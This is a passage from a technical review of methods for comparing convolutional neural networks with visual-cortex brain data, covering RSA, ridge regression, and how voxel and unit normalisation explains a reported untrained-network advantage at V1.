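
where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two patterns, across voxels for the brain and across units for the network. With 720 images, each table has 258,840 entries. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two tables. It is high if pairs of images that produce similar patterns in the brain also produce similar patterns in the network.

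The other method is regression. For each voxel, the researcher predicts the response $y_i$ to image $i$ from the activations $x_i$, choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - b - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, which makes this ridge regression. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to images left out of the fit. Regression can give useless units little weight and amplify weak ones, whereas RSA in its basic form does not reweight units.

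Brain responses are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers estimate the highest expected score, called the noise ceiling, from how well different people's responses agree.

### The case for architecture

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, used RSA to compare networks with responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), an area late in the visual pathway, of 15 adults to 92 images. They tested the standard AlexNet and a variant that has batch normalisation and begins with fixed Sobel filters, which remove colour and increase local contrast. With random weights, the variant matched IT better than the trained standard AlexNet did, and the difference was significant in four of seven layers. Training the variant, with or without category labels, made its match worse.

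In the standard AlexNet, training improved the match with IT in every layer but the first, so the case for architecture rests on the variant. The variant also starts with a hand-designed edge detector rather than a random layer. Truzzi and Cusack reply that in earlier work an edge detector alone had modeled IT poorly, but random layers might do much better with edges as input than with raw pixels. The variant trained with labels also classified only 35.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 56.6% for the standard AlexNet, so it may not be a good example of what training does. None of the networks reached the noise ceiling. In a follow-up, *Understanding CNNs as a Model of the Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) argued that researchers need to know why a network resembles the brain as well as how much.

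Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner compared three kinds of untrained network in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they increased the number of random features in each network's last layer, then fitted linear maps from these features to recordings from monkey V4 and IT and to human MRI responses. All three kinds predicted the brain responses better as features were added, but convolutional networks improved far more and in some cases rivalled a trained AlexNet.

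The linear map is trained on brain data, and a wider layer gives it more random features to combine, so some improvement with width is to be expected. The difference between the three kinds of network is more informative because all of them got wider. It supports the idea that convolution and pooling suit models of the visual cortex.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) describes a search for convolutional architectures that match brain data. The resulting networks had random weights, yet they matched the data better than trained classifiers under both regression and RSA. But these networks are not a control for learning, because the search selected them for matching brain data and the classifiers were not trained to do so.

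It's also unclear which brain areas random networks match. Farahat's doctoral thesis (2025) reports that sufficiently complex random networks predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. Truzzi and Cusack's result, however, was for a late area.

### An untrained network ahead at V1

In April 2026, Leutenegger reported that an untrained network with three convolutional blocks matched human V1 better than its trained version did. The trained version learned from 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each 32 pixels wide, and classified 75% of test images correctly. To measure the match with V1, Leutenegger averaged each of the first block's 32 channels over the whole image and used RSA to compare these averages with three people's V1 responses to 720 photographs of objects from the THINGS collection.

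In the corrected version of the paper, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022 with photographs 224 pixels wide. These scores are low, but the lower estimate of the noise ceiling was only 0.051. The untrained network thus seemed to match V1 about as well as the data allowed, but so did the average brightness of each photograph, a single number, which scored 0.054.

The lead depended on image size. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, found that it grew steadily from −0.001 at 32 pixels to +0.030 at 224. This August paper tested several explanations:

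| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation has no effect in the untrained network | Recalibrate it at the size tested | Lead at 224 pixels still +0.022 to +0.027 |
| Networks match best at the size they trained on | Test two networks trained at 224 pixels | Both matched V1 better at smaller sizes |
| Larger photographs contain more detail | Shrink them to 32 pixels, then enlarge them to 224 | Lead was +0.035 |

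A 3 × 3 filter covers about 9% of the image's width at 32 pixels and 1.3% at 224, so image size also changes what a first-layer unit responds to. Laskar and colleagues considered receptive fields when they chose the image size for their V2 fits, but many similar studies do not.

Batch normalisation caused a separate error in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026). The paper reported that two learning rules modelled on biology preserved the match with V1 better than ordinary training did. But the code for those rules left batch normalisation in training mode during testing, so it rescaled each batch of test images by that batch's own averages. In the original analysis, the V1 score changed by +0.001 over training under one of the rules, predictive coding. The corrected change was −0.040, a larger drop than the 0.031 under ordinary training.

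### A response profile shared by all trials

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained network's lead to how the voxels were normalised. Some voxels have higher measured responses than others whatever the image, which gives all the response patterns a common profile. The correlation used in RSA doesn't remove this profile, because it subtracts each pattern's average over voxels, not each voxel's average over images.

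A standard identity for correlations shows how much this can matter. Let $a_i$ be the correlation between image $i$'s pattern and the shared profile, and let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between what remains of two patterns once the profile is gone. Then

$$r_{ij} = a_i a_j + \sqrt{(1-a_i^2)(1-a_j^2)}\;\rho_{ij}$$

If $a_i = a_j = 0.9$, the profile alone contributes 0.81 to the correlation, and everything else about the two images can change it by at most 0.19 in either direction. If $a_i = a_j = 0.5$, the profile contributes only 0.25. When the profile is strong, the table therefore mostly reflects one number per image, which is how close its pattern is to the profile.

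Leutenegger had originally standardised each voxel over all 9,840 trials of a person's scans. All 720 photographs came from one of the 12 scanning sessions, and that session's average pattern differed from the overall average, so a profile common to the 720 trials remained. Subtracting the session's average cut the lead from +0.030 to +0.005. Without any normalisation, the lead rose to +0.100.

Leutenegger's second dataset was the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), using eight people's responses to 515 photographs. With the dataset's standard normalisation, which works within each session, the untrained network trailed in all eight people, by 0.012 on average. Leutenegger then predicted, before downloading the unnormalised responses, that the untrained network would lead on those. It led in all eight people, by 0.116 on average. This is strong evidence that the normalisation matters, because the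 people, photographs and networks were the same in both analyses.

The lead also depended on whether Leutenegger standardised the network's units. If units have different average activations, the network's patterns share a profile too. Standardising each unit over the 720 photographs turned the lead of 0.030 into a deficit of 0.011, even with the original brain data. It also removed nearly all the effect of image size.

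The untrained network scored higher on the unnormalised NSD data because its table reflected closeness to its own shared profile more than the trained network's did, and this component dominated the brain's table. The correlation between the table and this closeness was 0.88 for the brain, 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained one. The two networks were almost equally good at predicting which photographs produce patterns close to the brain's profile, with correlations of 0.189 and 0.187. Removing the component from both the network and brain tables changed the untrained network's lead from +0.116 to −0.009.

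### Regression and a simple baseline

A shared profile adds the same amount to a voxel's response on every trial, so the constant $b$ in the regression accounts for it. In Leutenegger's regressions, the trained network scored higher in both datasets and at every level of spatial detail. The table gives V1 scores with each channel averaged within the cells of a 4 × 4 grid.

| Features | THINGS | NSD |
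|---|---|---|
| Luminance and contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |

The luminance-and-contrast baseline beat every network in both datasets. It consists of two maps of the photograph, one of brightness and one of contrast in small windows, averaged over the same grid. Even when reduced to two numbers per photograph, with no spatial detail, it scored 0.081 on THINGS, compared with 0.064 for the trained network's 32 channels.

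This doesn't mean that V1 responds only to brightness and contrast. On the 4 × 4 grid, the baseline has 32 features and the networks have 512, and it can be hard to fit good weights for so many with only 720 photographs. Adding the trained network's features to the baseline lowered the THINGS score from 0.106 to 0.090, even though all the baseline features were still included. Leutenegger tried giving the two groups of features separate penalties, but that method failed its own check. Still, if two numbers per photograph can beat a trained network, the trained network's lead over an untrained one at V1 is weak evidence that it has learned anything specifically like V1. In an object-selective area of the NSD data, both networks beat the baseline.

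Trained networks don't predict neural responses better than untrained ones in every study that uses regression. Truzzi and Cusack cite earlier work in which random weights predicted the responses of mouse neurons about as well as trained weights did.

### Which claims the correction affects

The November paper combined different ways of normalising units and voxels with different distance measures, for a total of 28 distinct analyses. On THINGS, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and the trained one in 9, while the other 14 were undecided. On NSD with standard normalisation, the trained network was clearly ahead in 13 and the untrained one in none.

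Four of the five THINGS analyses that favoured the untrained network used Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two patterns. A shared profile cancels out of those differences, so it can't explain the untrained network's advantage in these four analyses. Leutenegger does not explain the advantage, and it did not recur in NSD.

Leutenegger wrote down rules for 88 predictions before running the analyses that tested them, and 24 predictions failed. Some of the failures ruled out simpler explanations. For example, Leutenegger predicted that removing differences in brightness and contrast would cut the THINGS lead to 0.010 or less, but it left a lead of 0.016. The prediction that the untrained network would more closely follow the strength of the brain's responses to each photograph held in only one of three people in THINGS and five of eight in NSD. Not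 all of the successful predictions are independent confirmation, because Leutenegger wrote many of the rules after seeing earlier results. Even the planned regression on THINGS was not blind, because some of its results were already known.

The correction undermines the April paper's claim that the untrained network is ahead at V1 and the August paper's explanation that image size determines the lead. It also undermines the May paper's remaining claim that training reduces the match with V1. The trained network still has an advantage in the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects, although the advantage falls from 0.011 to 0.007 with standardised units.

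Leutenegger did not re-test Truzzi and Cusack's result, which concerns a different brain area, different networks and different data. That result relies on RSA, so it would be worth repeating with centred units and voxels. Kazemian and colleagues used linear maps. If these maps included a constant for each voxel or neuron, as is usual, a shared profile could not have produced their result.

This problem does not affect the VGG-16 curves either, because feature information $U$ treats each unit separately, and adding a constant to all of a unit's activations shifts the bins by the same amount.

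### Dimensions that trained networks share

A study of many networks gives clearer evidence for training in late layers. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, published in May 2026, took activations from the layer just before the output of 162 vision models, for 22,248 photographs of objects. It measured the similarity of every two photographs $i$ and $j$ as

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

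where $z_i$ is the pattern of activations for photograph $i$ and $\sigma$ sets the scale. It then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions, each of which assigns every photograph a weight of zero or more. A dimension might have high weights for animals, for instance, or for red things.

The researchers measured how widely a dimension recurs by pairing it with one dimension in each of the other models and averaging the squared cosine similarities, with a correction for chance. A score of 1 would mean the same dimension appears in every model, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The highest score was 0.54. Human raters found no common theme in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions and 4% of the most widely shared ones.

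Untrained networks scored near the bottom of this scale, as did raw pixels and random noise. Some dimensions recur across untrained networks, including those that predicted people's odd-one-out judgments, but trained networks share different ones. Agreement among untrained networks is therefore a poor guide to what trained networks have in common.

The problem at V1 can't explain this result, because any constant added to a unit's activation cancels in $z_i - z_j$. But units with large variation count for more, so differences in scale between units could still affect the scores. The two findings are compatible, since the main comparison concerns late layers and the V1 dispute concerns the first layer.

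### Choosing an analysis for hybrids

Nobody seems to have compared the hybrid VGG-16 with brain data. The shared profile would probably affect a comparison that used RSA, because random ReLU layers make the patterns for different images more alike. If every pair of photographs reached a similarity of 0.87, the idealised figure for ten random layers, each pre-ReLU pattern in the next layer would correlate at about 0.93 with the average pattern. A hybrid could then match V1 better or worse than the trained network mainly because of this profile. Subtracting each unit's average over the photographs, and each voxel's average within a session, would remove the profile.

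Using more than one readout would also help. Regression would show whether the random layers still contain the information needed to predict a voxel's response, even if their dissimilarities don't match those of the brain. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) takes an intermediate approach, fitting weights to a network's features and layers before comparing its dissimilarities with those of IT. For the hybrid VGG-16, a linear decoder for contrast or orientation could be the second readout alongside $U$. A researcher should standardise the units before fitting a decoder that penalises large weights. Otherwise, the penalty would affect trained and random layers differently just because their activations differ in size.

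The orientation hybrid's late units contain more information about orientation than the trained network's, but some of it could be information about contrast. Photographs of buildings, for example, may have both strong vertical lines and high contrast. A unit that follows only contrast would then carry some information about orientation, and contrast information rises in the random layers of hybrids. As a simple baseline, a researcher could treat each patch's contrast as a unit's activation and calculate how much information it gives about orientation. A stricter test would shuffle the orientation labels among patches of similar contrast and recalculate $U$ for the hybrid's units. Any information that remained, beyond the usual sampling bias, would come from contrast.
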